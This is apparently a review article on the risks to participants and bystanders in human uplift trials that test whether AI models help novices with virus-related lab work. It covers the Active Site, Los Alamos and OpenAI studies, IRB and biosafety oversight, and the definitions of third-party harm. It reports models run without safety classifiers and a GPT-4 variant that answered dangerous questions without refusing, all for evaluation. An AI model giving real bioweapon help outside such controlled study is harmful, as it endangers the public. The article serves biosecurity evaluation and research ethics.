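# Risk to participants and bystanders in human trials of dangerous AI capabilities

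## Why researchers test dangerous AI capabilities on people

Human trials of dangerous AI capabilities are experiments in which researchers give people an AI system and measure whether it helps them do something harmful, or a safe imitation of it. In the most hands-on trials, people with almost no laboratory experience spend weeks in a lab attempting tasks that resemble the steps of making a virus. Some have an AI system and others have only the internet, as in the 153-person trial that Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) describe in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*. Before such a trial begins, someone has to decide whether it is safe enough to run. Volunteers could get hurt or infected. They could also endanger people outside the study by carrying contamination home or misusing the skills they learned.

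Human trials are one form of dangerous-capability evaluation, which tests whether an AI system can do, or help someone do, something that could cause serious harm. Leading AI companies have committed to running these evaluations regularly. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025), a proposed standard for reporting evaluation results, cites the companies' own safety policies, their voluntary commitments to the White House, and the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI.

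*Dual-use capabilities of concern of biological AI models* (Pannu, Bloomfield and colleagues) describes the main ways to test a model for dangerous capabilities. Evaluators can put automated questions to the model, have people or other AI models try to draw harmful output from it (red-teaming), or run a human uplift study, which compares how people do on a task with and without the model. Uplift studies can change how a company treats a model. Anthropic saw notable uplift in its own trials on acquiring biological weapons, and *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) lists that result among the reasons its Claude Opus 4 model received a stricter safety designation.

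### What uplift measures and what benchmarks miss

Uplift is the gain in what a person can do with an AI system over what they can do with ordinary tools such as internet search. Vaccaro, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Human-AI Safety*, propose writing it as a ratio:

$$U = \frac{\text{performance of people with the AI system}}{\text{performance of people without it}}$$

A value of 1 means that the system adds nothing, and a value of 5 means that people do five times as well with it. If nobody succeeds without the system and somebody succeeds with it, the ratio is infinite, which Vaccaro and colleagues read as a sign that the system has made a new kind of actor dangerous. In a small trial, however, the ratio may be infinite only because the comparison group is small. When none of ten people in that group succeeds, the true success rate could still be as high as about 26% (the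 one-sided 95% upper confidence bound). Recruiting more people reduces this uncertainty but exposes more people to whatever hazard the trial carries.

A risk rating also depends on the baseline. Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), on a model whose weights anyone can download, rates a risk as "Limited" partly on the ground that the model does not materially expand the threats relative to comparable downloadable models. A model could in principle receive that rating and still give a novice much more help than a search engine would.

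Testing a model with written questions costs far less than running a laboratory study with people, and models do very well on such tests. When Zhang and colleagues wrote, a leading model had outscored 94% of expert virologists on the Virology Capabilities Test, a set of questions about troubleshooting laboratory work. For at least two reasons, such a score does not establish that anyone with access to the model has an expert's abilities.

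One reason to test people is that written exams don't measure hands-on skill. Growing living cells requires sterile technique and the ability to recognize unhealthy cells, which people mostly learn by practicing or watching someone else. In *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory*, Romero-Severson, Harvey and colleagues (2025) argue that skill, more than knowledge, is often the main barrier for an untrained person. In their early sessions, a version of ChatGPT that could handle video and audio kept producing instructions to press a red button on equipment that had no red button, a failure that no written exam would have caught.

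Benchmarks also leave out the conversation between a novice and the model. Experts write benchmark questions in technical language, whereas a novice may not know what to ask or may not notice when the answer is wrong. Zhang and colleagues compared novices using models with models working alone. On one molecular biology test, the best model alone scored 0.492, while novices using models scored 0.253, about half as high. But on the biology questions they used from Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of very hard academic problems, novices using models scored 0.278 and the best model alone scored 0.211. A benchmark score can therefore overstate or understate what a novice will achieve, and it is hard to see how anyone could find out which without having a novice use the system.

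### Planning, computing and bench work

Researchers have run uplift studies on paper, on computers and in laboratories, and the physical hazard rises in that order.

OpenAI's *Building an early warning system for LLM-aided biological threat creation* (2024) is the early landmark among studies done on paper. OpenAI recruited 50 biology experts with doctorates and 50 student-level participants to answer written questions covering the stages of creating a biological threat. Half of each group could use the internet and GPT-4, then the company's leading model, while the other half could use only the internet. On a ten-point accuracy scale, experts with GPT-4 scored 0.88 points higher than those without it, and students scored 0.25 points higher, but neither difference was statistically significant. The result offers little evidence about the much stronger models that followed.

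That study carried some risk even though nobody in it handled a pathogen. The experts used a special version of GPT-4 that answered dangerous questions without refusing. OpenAI vetted the participants and built each task around a different biological agent to limit the spread of harmful knowledge among them. It also gave this concern as one reason for stopping at 100 people, which left the study able to detect only very large effects.

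Computer-based studies test more of the scientific work itself. Zhang and colleagues, a team from the data and evaluation company Scale AI, the biosecurity organisation SecureBio and two universities, gave 57 novices problems in virology, molecular biology and DNA design, with up to 13 hours for the longest. Access to AI models raised accuracy from about 5% to over 17%. (The paper's headline figure, "4.16× more accurate", comes with a confidence interval for an odds ratio, which is higher than the plain ratio of the two accuracies, about 3.4.) Scale AI says the team kept the study entirely digital to limit potential harm, since a participant would still have to turn any knowledge into physical action. The study therefore can't show whether the gains would carry over to real laboratories, which Zhang and colleagues call an urgent open question.

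In laboratory trials, a mistake can injure someone. Romero-Severson and colleagues ran a pilot in which ten employees of Los Alamos National Laboratory, a US government research centre, tried to make common laboratory bacteria produce a precursor of insulin. None of the ten had worked in a biology laboratory. The researchers rank safety first among the qualities such a task should have, ahead of how well it represents a real threat. They require that the task use no hazardous materials directly and that no likely mistake create any. A task fails this standard if two harmless substances on the shelf become dangerous when combined, even if the instructions never call for combining them.

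*Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review of the field, warns against directly comparing uplift estimates from written, computer-based and laboratory work. It recommends separately measuring information finding, planning, troubleshooting, physical execution and recovery from failure.

The laboratory studies use surrogate tasks, which are harmless but demand skills like those a harmful task would need. It is hard to know how well a surrogate represents the harmful task. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest accepting a surrogate only if performance on it predicts performance on similar tasks, for example by explaining more than a quarter of the variation in new data. This check is sensible, but researchers must still extrapolate from the tasks they can safely test to the one they fear. A more realistic surrogate reduces that extrapolation but usually makes the trial more dangerous.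 McCaslin and colleagues accept safety as a valid reason to collect no human comparison data, giving the example of an evaluation that would require people to synthesise prohibited substances.

### Who checks a trial before it starts

Informed consent is the first protection for participants. Researchers explain what the study involves and what could go wrong, and the person freely agrees or declines, and may leave later without penalty. Consent is not enough on its own, because people can agree to things that no one should have offered them. In the United States, an institutional review board (IRB) must also approve research on people where federal rules apply. Many other countries call this board a research ethics committee. Under the test in the University of Nevada, Reno's *351. Research Risks*, risks to participants should be reasonable in relation to any benefits to them and to the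 importance of the knowledge the study may yield.

An IRB also asks whether a study poses more than minimal risk. US rules define minimal risk as harm or discomfort no more likely and no more severe than people ordinarily encounter in daily life or in routine physical or psychological examinations. Drawing a little blood from a healthy adult qualifies. The Code of Federal Regulations' *Protection of Human Subjects* (2021) allows expedited review of some minimal-risk research, and CTSpedia's *What Makes Some Research "Minimal Risk?"* notes that IRBs may waive or modify informed consent for some of it.

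The University of Washington's *minimal risk* entry bases the standard on the general population's daily life, so a study cannot count a danger as ordinary merely because its participants face it at work. The university also counts psychological, social, economic and legal risks alongside physical ones. The definition compares the likelihood and severity of harm and does not require the activity to be familiar. A novice working with mild materials in a bench trial might therefore face only minimal risk, even though few people spend their days in a biology laboratory. A small change in the materials could alter that assessment.

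The federal rules do not cover every study. Romero-Severson and colleagues point out that research without federal funding may not require formal review, though they recommend seeking it anyway. This gap matters because AI companies run some of the trials themselves.

Laboratory work with biological agents or recombinant DNA (DNA that scientists have joined together from different sources) comes before another body, the institutional biosafety committee (IBC). An IBC looks at the organisms and procedures, and asks what could infect a worker or escape from the room. It uses two scales that are easy to confuse because both run from 1 to 4:

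- A risk group describes the organism. Group 1 organisms do not cause disease in healthy adults, while those in group 4 are likely to cause serious or fatal disease for which treatments or vaccines are not usually available.
- A biosafety level describes the laboratory and how people work in it. Level 1 is an ordinary teaching bench with basic hygiene. Level 2 adds restricted access, protective equipment and enclosed cabinets for work that could throw droplets into the air. At level 4, workers use sealed cabinets or full-body suits with their own air supply.

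The numbers often match, but a committee can require a higher level for a procedure that makes infection more likely. Biosafety levels also assume training and competent supervision. An uplift trial only partly fits this assumption. Its organisers can teach safety, as Hong and colleagues did in their level 2 laboratory, but they have to withhold much of the technical instruction because they want to measure how far people get without it.

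### Risk to some for the benefit of others

Medical ethicists have long debated a version of this problem. The central question, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Clinical Research*, is when researchers may expose some people to a risk of harm for the benefit of others. A patient who tries an experimental cancer drug may benefit from it. A healthy volunteer who takes a single dose so that researchers can see whether humans tolerate the drug faces what the encyclopedia calls a net risk, which no expected medical benefit to the volunteer offsets.

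Uplift trials resemble medical studies in healthy volunteers. Participants may earn money and learn some laboratory technique, but nobody enrols to get well. Only the trial's social value, meaning the good its results can do for people other than the participants, could justify it. The path to that benefit is longer than most, because the result has to be informative, a company or government has to act on it, and the action has to prevent harm that would otherwise have occurred. The encyclopedia observes that ethical concern tends to grow as the path from risk to benefit becomes longer and more tenuous.

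Participants who think a trial is too risky can decline to take part, or withdraw partway through. Bystanders, people outside the study whom it could harm, have no such choice and will probably never learn that the study took place. Like everyone else, they benefit if the trial helps to prevent an attack. But people who live near the laboratory face the added risk of a local accident, and they benefit no more than people on another continent.

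## What laboratory trials have asked people to do

The danger these trials have posed to participants and bystanders depends mainly on what people handled at the bench and what they could have made from it. The materials used so far have been low-hazard. Hong and colleagues ran the largest public trial in 2025 at Active Site, a research nonprofit. Their published account describes most of the precautions they took but leaves some important questions unanswered.

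### The Active Site trial

Between June 26 and August 22, 2025, 153 people came to a laboratory in Cambridge, Massachusetts, for up to 39 four-hour sessions each. They counted as novices because they had little bench experience, though half came from the biological sciences. Most were undergraduates. An independent statistician randomly assigned 77 participants to use AI systems as well as the internet and 76 to use the internet alone. The AI group could choose among the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, including two released during the trial.

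The researchers wanted to imitate someone trying to build a virus from a known genetic sequence without expert help. They divided that project into skills and set five tasks: measuring tiny volumes of liquid, keeping human cells alive over several generations, assembling pieces of DNA, getting human cells to produce a virus, and measuring the amount of a particular RNA molecule in a sample. They called the second, third and fourth tasks the core sequence. For each task, participants received a goal but no method. They had to work out a procedure and pick materials from an inventory that included irrelevant ones, and they could try as many times as they liked.

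Hardly anyone finished. Four of the 77 people with AI systems (5.2%) and five of the 76 without (6.6%) succeeded at all three core tasks, a gap that chance easily explains (P = 0.759). The AI group did somewhat better on four of the five individual tasks, according to the rounded success rates in Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?*:

| Task | AI and internet | Internet only |
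|---|---|---|
| Measuring liquids | 82% | 78% |
| Growing human cells | 69% | 55% |
| Assembling DNA | 16% | 18% |
| Producing a virus | 18% | 12% |
| Measuring RNA | 10% | 7% |

None of these differences was statistically significant among everyone enrolled. But among the 128 people who attended at least 35 sessions, the AI group did significantly better at growing cells (80% against 62.5%). Both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource, ahead of any single AI model.

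Because so few people completed the harder tasks, Hong and colleagues also ran an unplanned analysis that combined the results of all five tasks. They estimated that AI access multiplies a novice's chance of success on a typical task of this kind by 1.42, with a 95% credible interval from 0.74 to 2.62. The trial was too small to narrow that range much, so the models of mid-2025 might have cut the success rate by a quarter or more than doubled it, though a modest improvement is most likely.

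The nine novices who completed the "core sequence" passed three separate tests, though the phrase could suggest that they built a virus from scratch. In one task participants assembled DNA, but in another they put different DNA into cells, which the organisers had supplied ready-made. The organisers also simplified the DNA assembly and left out buying materials and setting up a laboratory. Hong and colleagues warn against concluding that their participants could have run a whole project on their own.

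### How the organisers limited the hazard

Separating the tasks made the trial less realistic, but it was also the main safety measure. Hong and colleagues describe the tasks as "chemically and biologically discontinuous". By design, a participant who succeeded at every task would have several harmless products that did not combine into a dangerous one. The human cells had tested negative for human pathogens, the bacteria were a harmless laboratory strain, and the virus does not cause disease. The RNA in the last task was unrelated to any of these. Active Site adds that the virus cannot replicate on its own and that people generally find it easier to build than influenza.

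The human cells were officially the most hazardous material in the room, because they belong to risk group 2 and the bacteria and virus belong to group 1. Laboratories commonly handle human cells at biosafety level 2 because a culture can carry an undetected infection. So the cells, rather than the virus, probably required a level 2 laboratory.

Participants had to complete biosafety training, online and in person, before they started. The organisers excluded anyone who could not complete it or who refused to follow the safety rules, and they required participants to know enough English to understand written safety instructions. Trained safety officers watched the participants throughout. Safety advice must sometimes have been hard to separate from technical help, because telling a novice to stop contaminating a dish is both a safety instruction and a useful technical hint.

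Participants were supposed to show that they could measure liquids accurately before moving on, but this precaution was weaker than it looks. So many failed at first that the organisers lowered the standard on the second day, and they let anyone still failing on day 10 proceed to growing cells and assembling DNA. About a fifth of those enrolled never met the original standard. This probably mattered little with the materials used, and the test seems to have been meant more as a check of basic skill than as a safety measure. In a trial using infectious material, a committee would want to know in advance whether the organisers could relax such a test if too many people failed it.

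The AI systems could also lead people into mistakes. Hong and colleagues found that the models frequently produced wrong DNA sequences and recommended the wrong materials for the assembly task. The AI group first requested materials sooner than the internet group, but asked for the correct ones at a similar rate. Here wrong answers caused delays, but they could have caused more harm if the items on the shelves had failed the safety test that Romero-Severson and colleagues set for likely mistakes. The Active Site trial gave novices an inventory to choose from and unlimited attempts, so they could make many different mistakes. Hong and colleagues' section on risk mitigation covers the biological materials but not the chemicals.

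The trial ran the models without their safety classifiers, separate programs that screen conversations and block dangerous ones. The classifiers could have made the models look less capable than they are by blocking legitimate questions about laboratory virology. Without them, 77 people had access for eight weeks to models that would answer at least some questions that the public versions would have blocked. Hong and colleagues do not say whether the companies also loosened the refusals they train into the models themselves.

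Participants could use their assigned AI systems only on the study's own devices and only during sessions, and monitoring software recorded their use. They could not send email, use messaging apps or post on forums. Hong and colleagues present these rules as ways to measure usage and to keep outside help from distorting the comparison. The rules would also have made it harder to misuse the models unnoticed, provided that someone was checking the logs for dangerous questions during the trial, but Hong and colleagues don't report whether anyone did.

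Outside reviewers assessed the trial before it began. An IRB run by the company Advarra approved the protocol and every amendment, and an institutional biosafety committee also approved it. An advisory board of experts in biosecurity, virology and national security commented on the design, assessed the ethical risks of publishing, and authorised publication. Two of the trial's funders each had a seat on that board: Sentinel Bio, which funds biosecurity work, and the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body that leading AI companies set up. Hong and colleagues state that the funders had no authority over the trial's design or conduct, but these two had a say, through the board, in whether the results could be published.

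According to METR (2026), the trial cost $1.9 million and took the full attention of four people for more than a year. METR is a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, and one of its researchers helped lead the trial.

### What the published account leaves out

Hong and colleagues do not report whether anyone had an accident, injury or infection. Perhaps nothing happened, or perhaps they did not think minor incidents worth including. The omission is odd because they state that the study meets the CONSORT 2025 guidelines for reporting randomised trials, which say a report should cover harms in each group.

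Participants attended 37 sessions on average, which comes to roughly 22,600 hours that novices spent in and around a working laboratory. Reviewers of the next trial would learn a lot from a simple count of spills, cuts and near misses over that time. Without one, they have to estimate the accident rate from laboratories with properly trained staff.

The published entry criteria cover only age, availability, English and laboratory experience. Hong and colleagues do not mention checking criminal records or screening for people who might want the skills for a bad purpose, though Active Site may have done so without reporting it. OpenAI vetted participants even for its written study. The criteria also omit health, although a spill could be more dangerous for someone with a weakened immune system.

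It is also unclear what participants knew about the study's purpose. All of them gave written consent, and the recruitment and consent materials stressed that they could decline or leave without losing pay for time already spent. Hong and colleagues do not say how those materials explained the study or whether participants learned that the tasks stood in for the work of making a dangerous virus.

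### Smaller laboratory studies

The Los Alamos pilot was much smaller. Romero-Severson and colleagues gave five participants ChatGPT o1 and the internet, and another five the internet alone. The insulin task took about three days, and everyone could try it twice. On the first attempt, three of the five people with ChatGPT finished, compared with one of the five without it. After second attempts, the ChatGPT group's total rose to four. The researchers report a total of three for the other group, but they describe only one success on the first attempt and one more on the second, which makes two. The groups were too small for either total to settle whether the AI system helped.

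The safety arrangements resembled those of the later trial, but supervision was closer. The laboratory's human subjects review board approved the study, and participants gave written consent and completed the laboratory's required training. Each person worked alone while observers watched, and an expert helped anyone who got stuck. Active Site's participants had no such help. The expert's help probably made the work safer, because a confused novice with an expert at hand has less reason to improvise, but it also weakened the measurement, since some people succeeded only after a hint.

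Romero-Severson and colleagues found that their task was too easy to separate the two groups well. They suggest making a future task harder with time limits, missing ingredients or mislabelled samples. None of these requires a more dangerous organism, so they can make a trial more demanding without adding much physical hazard. Mislabelled samples do need care under the researchers' own safety rule. A participant who trusts a false label could combine things that nobody intended to mix, so mislabelling is safe only if every possible mix-up is harmless.

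They also recommend splitting a task into stages that people can attempt even if they failed the previous one. This is meant to show where novices get stuck. It can also make the trial safer, because organisers who supply fresh materials at each stage can choose ones that don't build on the last. Active Site's trial worked partly in this way.

Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced AI systems, have also run laboratory studies with people. Hong and colleagues cite both, along with the Los Alamos pilot, and describe the earlier hands-on work as small (ten people or fewer), short, or both. These studies therefore exposed far fewer people for far less time than the Active Site trial did. That description doesn't show how hazardous their materials were or who reviewed the studies, and a short study with a harmful organism could easily be more dangerous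 than a long one with harmless bacteria.

### Newer projects and more realistic designs

Active Site planned another novice project for June 26 to August 21, 2026. The job notice, *Humanities Research Fellow*, offered $26.25 an hour and a bonus to people with less than two weeks of laboratory experience. They would work with or without an AI system in level 1 and level 2 laboratories, on tasks such as assembling DNA, growing human cells and inserting DNA into them. This is probably the "new 2026 novice uplift study" listed as a source of expected data in MATS's *Active Site*, a page for prospective research fellows. Judging by the advertised tasks, the physical hazard would be about the same as in 2025.

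The notice describes the purpose as learning how people teach themselves biology and how AI can speed up research, and does not mention biosecurity. Active Site's *Synthetic Biology Associate*, a notice for a different job in the same year, names the risk of accidental or intentional misuse as the organisation's concern. Neither notice is a consent form or evidence of what the 2025 participants were told, and applicants to the novice project may have heard more in the interview and welcome session held before any offer. Still, an applicant who read only the first notice would not have learned from it why a biosecurity organisation wanted to observe humanities graduates growing cells.

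The second job, assembling genes with the help of AI, went to people with at least three months of independent laboratory research. Active Site did not advertise it as a trial, and students at that level are some way from being experts, but future trials may need participants with more experience than novices. METR notes that the 2025 trial directly tested one danger, that AI might let novices do laboratory work they otherwise could not. Whether AI helps teams of experts to design new weapons is a separate question, and METR wants researchers to begin piloting studies of expert uplift now. It expects these studies to be substantially harder to run and to need "more responsible oversight".

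METR would also like trials of this general kind at least twice a year. Even if each trial carries only a small chance of an accident, the chance of at least one accident grows with every new group of novices.

The trials whose materials are public kept people safe mainly by using surrogate tasks. Training and supervision helped, but the worst plausible accident was mild because nobody handled a dangerous organism. The physical risk in such trials is hard to object to, and most of the open questions concern consent, screening and what participants learn.

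A more realistic trial would give up some of that protection. Organisers could join the stages so that the product of one becomes the starting material for the next, or replace the harmless virus with one closer to a real threat. They could recruit experts, who would probably have fewer accidents but could do more with what they learned. It may also be harder to find a surrogate for expert work, because a test of whether people can invent something new has no established procedure to imitate. If organisers cannot answer the question with a harmless task, they have to decide whether the answer is worth a real hazard, possibly to people outside the laboratory as well.

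## Who counts as a bystander

A neighbour who falls ill after a laboratory accident is plainly a bystander. It is less clear whether the term covers a technician who works on the trial, or a person whom a former participant harms years later with skills learned in the trial. Research ethics has no agreed approach to bystanders. *Regulating impact on bystanders in clinical trials* (Eyal, Kimmelman and colleagues, 2019) reviewed the main guidelines, regulations and scholarship, and found that some hardly address bystanders while others give them stronger protection than the people enrolled.

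Jonathan Kimmelman, a medical ethicist at McGill University, gave one of the more precise definitions of bystander risk at a workshop of the US Office for Human Research Protections (OHRP), summarised in OHRP's *Review of Third-Party Research Risk* (2021). He defined it as the prospect of harm to "identifiable individuals or groups of individuals, other than research ...". The harm must be "a direct consequence of the research activities", as opposed to the knowledge those activities generate and its application. Kimmelman came to the subject through gene therapy, which often uses a modified virus that patients can shed, exposing the people around them.

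David Resnik, a bioethicist at the US National Institutes of Health, gave a similar definition of a "third party" at the same workshop. His definition covers identifiable people, groups and organisations that the research may directly affect, but excludes investigators as well as subjects.

Under Kimmelman's definition, a bystander is an identifiable person who is not a subject of the study and whose harm comes directly from the research activities, not from what the research reveals. Each of these three conditions is harder to apply to an uplift trial than it looks.

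### People the researchers are not studying

Regulators call a participant a "subject". *The Protection of Non-Subjects from Research Harm* (2022), which contains recommendations from SACHRP, the committee that advises the US health secretary on research with people, quotes the legal definition. A subject is a living person about whom an investigator either obtains and uses information or biological samples through an intervention or interaction, or obtains or uses identifiable private information.

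This definition depends on what the researchers collect, regardless of who is in danger. Daniel Nelson, a former director of the US Environmental Protection Agency's office for reviewing such research, gave OHRP's workshop the example of scientists who put air monitors on diesel tractors to learn what farmers might breathe at work. Because the scientists record nothing about the farmers, they are formally studying the tractor, and the driver is at most a third party.

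A person's status can also change. In SACHRP's view, people remain non-subjects if researchers gather information about them only to check whether the study has exposed them to harm, but may become subjects if the researchers use that information in a systematic investigation meant to produce general knowledge. If an uplift trial had a spill and the organisers tested participants' flatmates for infection, the flatmates would still be bystanders. If the organisers had set out to measure how often novices carry contamination home, the flatmates would be participants, and the organisers would owe them everything they owe other participants.

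### Whether anyone has to be identifiable

Resnik wanted to keep the condition that a third party be identifiable. He argued at OHRP's workshop that once researchers consider groups of people they cannot identify, the exercise begins to sound like making policy for the general public. The philosopher Jonathan Herington pointed out that researchers can remove a risk to a known person, such as a participant's partner, by leaving that participant out of the study, but may have to cancel the study to remove a risk to people nobody can identify.

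But Resnik also gave an awkward example, in which researchers release people while an anaesthetic is still affecting them and one of them kills somebody on the road. The researchers could have foreseen a crash, but they could not have known who would die in it.

Seema Shah, a medical ethicist at Northwestern University, rejected the condition for cases like this. She argued that when a participant's behaviour can put others at risk, researchers cannot confine their concern to identifiable people. Donn Colby, a physician who works on HIV cure trials, agreed. Participants in those trials stop taking the drugs that suppress the virus so that researchers can see whether a new treatment controls it. If the virus returns, participants can infect others. Colby cited two cases in which participants had infected regular partners whom the researchers knew and had already counselled. He said researchers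 would be less likely to learn of infections among casual partners. A rule limited to identifiable people would therefore exclude the partners who are hardest to protect because nobody can warn them.

Shah's objection seems right if "identifiable" means that researchers can name the person in advance. But the word could mean only that they can describe who is exposed, such as people who live with a participant or the other tenants of the building. Kimmelman's phrase "groups of individuals" allows this weaker reading, which would cover the drowsy driver's victim as one of the people using the roads nearby. The condition would then exclude few people, since almost any foreseeable harm falls on some group that researchers could describe.

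It may make more sense to ask whether researchers can identify the risk than whether they can identify the people it would harm. *Environmental Health Research Involving Human Subjects* (Resnik 2008) argues from a general duty to avoid causing harm that researchers should address risks to third parties when those risks "can be identified and prevented". It does not require that anyone know the victims' names. SACHRP likewise counts anyone who is, or is likely to be, exposed to risk from the research. It prefers the term "non-subject" to "bystander" because "bystander" suggests someone nearby, and some of these harms happen at a distance.

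Investigators can sometimes trace a harm afterwards even if they could not have predicted whom it would reach. In trials that deliberately infect volunteers, a volunteer could infect someone else, and the infection could then spread to many more people. Jamrozik and Selgelid (2020), in *Human infection challenge studies in endemic settings and/or low-income and middle-income countries*, suggest that health authorities could look for such spread by genetically typing local strains. Nobody could have identified the people infected this way when the trial began, but it would be strange to deny that the trial had harmed them.

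### Harm from the activity or from the findings

Kimmelman excludes harm that comes from the knowledge a study produces. At OHRP's workshop, he applied this to the chief executive of a drug company. Bad results may hurt the executive, but Kimmelman does not count the executive as a third party because the harm comes from the findings rather than the conduct of the trial.

Under US regulations, IRBs similarly should not count the possible long-range effects of applying the knowledge gained from a study, such as effects on public policy, among the study's risks. SACHRP considers this exclusion useful because such effects are speculative and usually depend on a long series of other events. It suggests judging harms by their "causal proximity", meaning how directly and immediately they stem from the research. If a participant in an infection study infects a relative, the relative's illness is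 proximate, but a rare reaction to a drug that a doctor prescribes for the illness outside its approved uses is remote.

Unlike Kimmelman, SACHRP counts some harms that come from releasing results. It imagines a study of aggression in the younger brothers of teenage offenders. The results could stigmatise the families, and SACHRP treats this as a direct effect that an IRB should consider. If the results led officials to put such families under closer surveillance, SACHRP would consider that harm too remote.

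When IRBs weigh the risks to subjects against the importance of the knowledge, they can count good uses of that knowledge in a study's favour, but the rule on long-range effects stops them from counting bad uses against it. This probably does little damage in most medical research, where few findings are dangerous. It could do more in an uplift trial, whose main finding is how much an AI system would help someone do something terrible. James Lavery, a global health ethicist who spoke at OHRP's workshop, defines third parties more broadly, as people with something at stake in either the conduct or the outcomes of research.

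Keeping the two kinds of harm apart is still useful in practice because researchers deal with them at different times. They have to prevent a laboratory accident before or during the trial, without knowing the results, but they can wait for the results before deciding what to publish, and can then withhold the dangerous parts. Leaving publication out of the definition of bystander risk is harmless as long as somebody does decide what to publish.

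Losing out to a trial participant in ordinary competition is at the limit of what might count as harm from research activities. In *The Ethics of Research That May Disadvantage Others*, Robertson (2020) considers studies whose treatment helps people compete for something scarce, such as a ventilator or a class grade. He argues that such research is typically permissible even though it leaves those who miss out worse off, and he contrasts it with direct harms such as infecting someone. Similarly, a novice who learned to grow cells in an uplift trial might beat another applicant to a laboratory job, but hardly anyone would call that applicant a bystander harmed by the trial.

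### Four ways an uplift trial could harm outsiders

The most familiar risk to bystanders is a laboratory accident. A fire or a release of infectious material could harm staff, other tenants of the building or people living nearby. Participants could also leave the laboratory with an infection or a contaminated belonging, such as a phone. Months or years later, a participant could misuse what they learned, even without malice. For example, somebody who enjoyed the trial might try careless experiments at home.

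The remaining route is publication risk, the risk that a study's published findings or methods help someone cause harm. The findings could show which AI systems help most and where novices still fail, and the methods could include task designs or records of participants' conversations with the models. Hong and colleagues, for example, report that their participants got usable step-by-step instructions for growing cells but struggled to get correct help with assembling DNA. A company can use such a result to decide which abilities to guard, but someone with bad intentions could in principle use it to decide which steps to seek a human expert's help with.

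The risk of publishing a trial's results also tends to grow with the size of the effect found. A finding of no uplift gives attackers little encouragement, while a large effect is more valuable as a warning but more dangerous to describe in detail. Researchers cannot control who reads the information or take it back, and the harm can reach anyone.

| Route | People it could harm | Under Kimmelman's definition |
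|---|---|---|
| Laboratory accident | Staff, other tenants, neighbours | Covered |
| Something carried out on a participant's body or belongings | Household members, other contacts, people they infect in turn | Covered, but later victims may be hard to identify |
| Skills that a participant later misuses | Victims of an attack or of a careless experiment | Disputed |
| Publication | Anyone harmed by a reader who uses the findings or methods | Excluded |

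Not every trial can endanger bystanders by all four routes. The study by Zhang and colleagues was entirely digital, so nobody could spill anything or carry an infection home. Any serious danger to outsiders had to come from what participants learned or what the researchers published. If acquired skill does not count, such a study poses almost no bystander risk under Kimmelman's definition, even if the material is dangerous.

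### Whether a learned skill is part of the research

One argument for treating acquired skill as part of the research activity is that participants gain it by practising during the sessions, and would keep it even if the researchers destroyed all the data and published nothing. In Active Site's trial, for example, Hong and colleagues barred participants from studying the tasks outside their sessions, so what the novices learned about those tasks over the eight weeks came mostly from the trial. Everyone also received four hours of instruction in using AI systems before random assignment, including those who then worked without AI.

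The wording of the rules supports the same conclusion. US regulations define research as systematic investigation designed to contribute to generalisable knowledge, so the "knowledge gained in the research" most naturally means generalisable findings. One undergraduate's ability to keep cells alive is a change the study made in a person, like the lingering anaesthetic, rather than a generalisable finding.

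A harm can be linked to a study even if it also depends on a participant's own choice. SACHRP gives the example of people in HIV prevention trials who take more sexual risks because they overestimate how well the experimental product protects them. This puts their partners at greater risk of infection, which SACHRP thinks IRBs can properly consider.

One argument against counting people harmed by skills learned in a trial is that a skill, like other knowledge, harms nobody until someone applies it. The HIV trial participants misunderstood their own protection, whereas a participant who builds a weapon has decided to hurt people. Lawyers speak of an "intervening cause" when another person acts between the original act and the injury, and Shah suggested at OHRP's workshop that the concept might help in assigning responsibility for harm to third parties. A deliberate attack years after a trial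 would be a very strong example. Counting acquired skill could also make the category of bystanders too broad. Universities teach people to grow cells and copy DNA every year, and nobody treats those whom the students might later harm as bystanders to the course.

The argument about the source of the skill seems the stronger of the two on whether skill belongs with the activity or with the findings. It does not settle whether the harm is direct, which depends on how much the trial adds to what the person could already do or easily learn elsewhere. Active Site's novices mostly practised techniques that ordinary biology courses cover, so the skills they gained probably added little danger. A trial that taught people to complete a hazardous process from start to finish would add much more, and its organisers could not easily claim that they had no part in the later harm.

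Organisers decide who acquires the skill in a trial and can screen people before enrolling them, but they cannot control who reads a paper. In this respect, misuse by a participant resembles an accident that the organisers could have tried to prevent, so it makes sense to consider it before the trial begins.

### Staff and households

Laboratory staff meet Kimmelman's definition as written, because they are not research subjects and an accident could injure them directly. Resnik's definition excludes investigators, but it is unclear whether it also excludes cleaners or safety officers. SACHRP counts members of the research team as non-subjects but treats them somewhat differently from other non-subjects. The employer's safety office usually manages occupational risks such as infections and needle injuries, and SACHRP asks IRBs mainly to be aware of these risks and to involve the right people.

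That division is reasonable for researchers, who chose to run the study and know what is in the room. It is less reasonable for people who handle what novices produce without seeing how they produced it. In the Active Site trial, two coordinators collected samples and passed them to colleagues for testing. Hong and colleagues mixed samples from both groups and identified participants only by codes, so that the testers could not tell who had used AI. This was good scientific practice, and the materials were harmless. If the material were hazardous, staff working under the same arrangement could not tell whether a tube came from a careful or careless participant.

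Participants could send the DNA they had assembled to an outside company for sequencing, and some did. The company's technicians had not helped design the trial and did not work for its organisers. If a novice had put something dangerous in a tube by mistake, the technicians would have been bystanders on either definition.

A participant's household is an easier case. The organisers can find out who lives there, and an infection that a participant brings home comes directly from the trial. Resnik's examples include relatives of patients who take radioactive iodine. Nelson gave OHRP's workshop the case of a university that fits some dormitory rooms with showers and toilets that run on recycled water. The students who live there consent, receive payment and know not to drink the water, but their visitors may not know about it.

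Harm to a participant's household is a harder case when the participant has broken the rules, for example by skipping a decontamination step before leaving. Nir Eyal, a bioethicist at Rutgers University who moderated the workshop's first session, asked whether researchers are responsible for harm that results from participants ignoring instructions. Holly Fernandez Lynch, a medical ethicist at the University of Pennsylvania, answered that volunteers in an infection study have a right to leave while they are still infectious, and researchers have to anticipate that some will. By the same reasoning, organisers who put novices in a laboratory should expect some of them to forget the rules, and they remain responsible if a flatmate falls ill as a result.

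### The Zurich persuasion experiment

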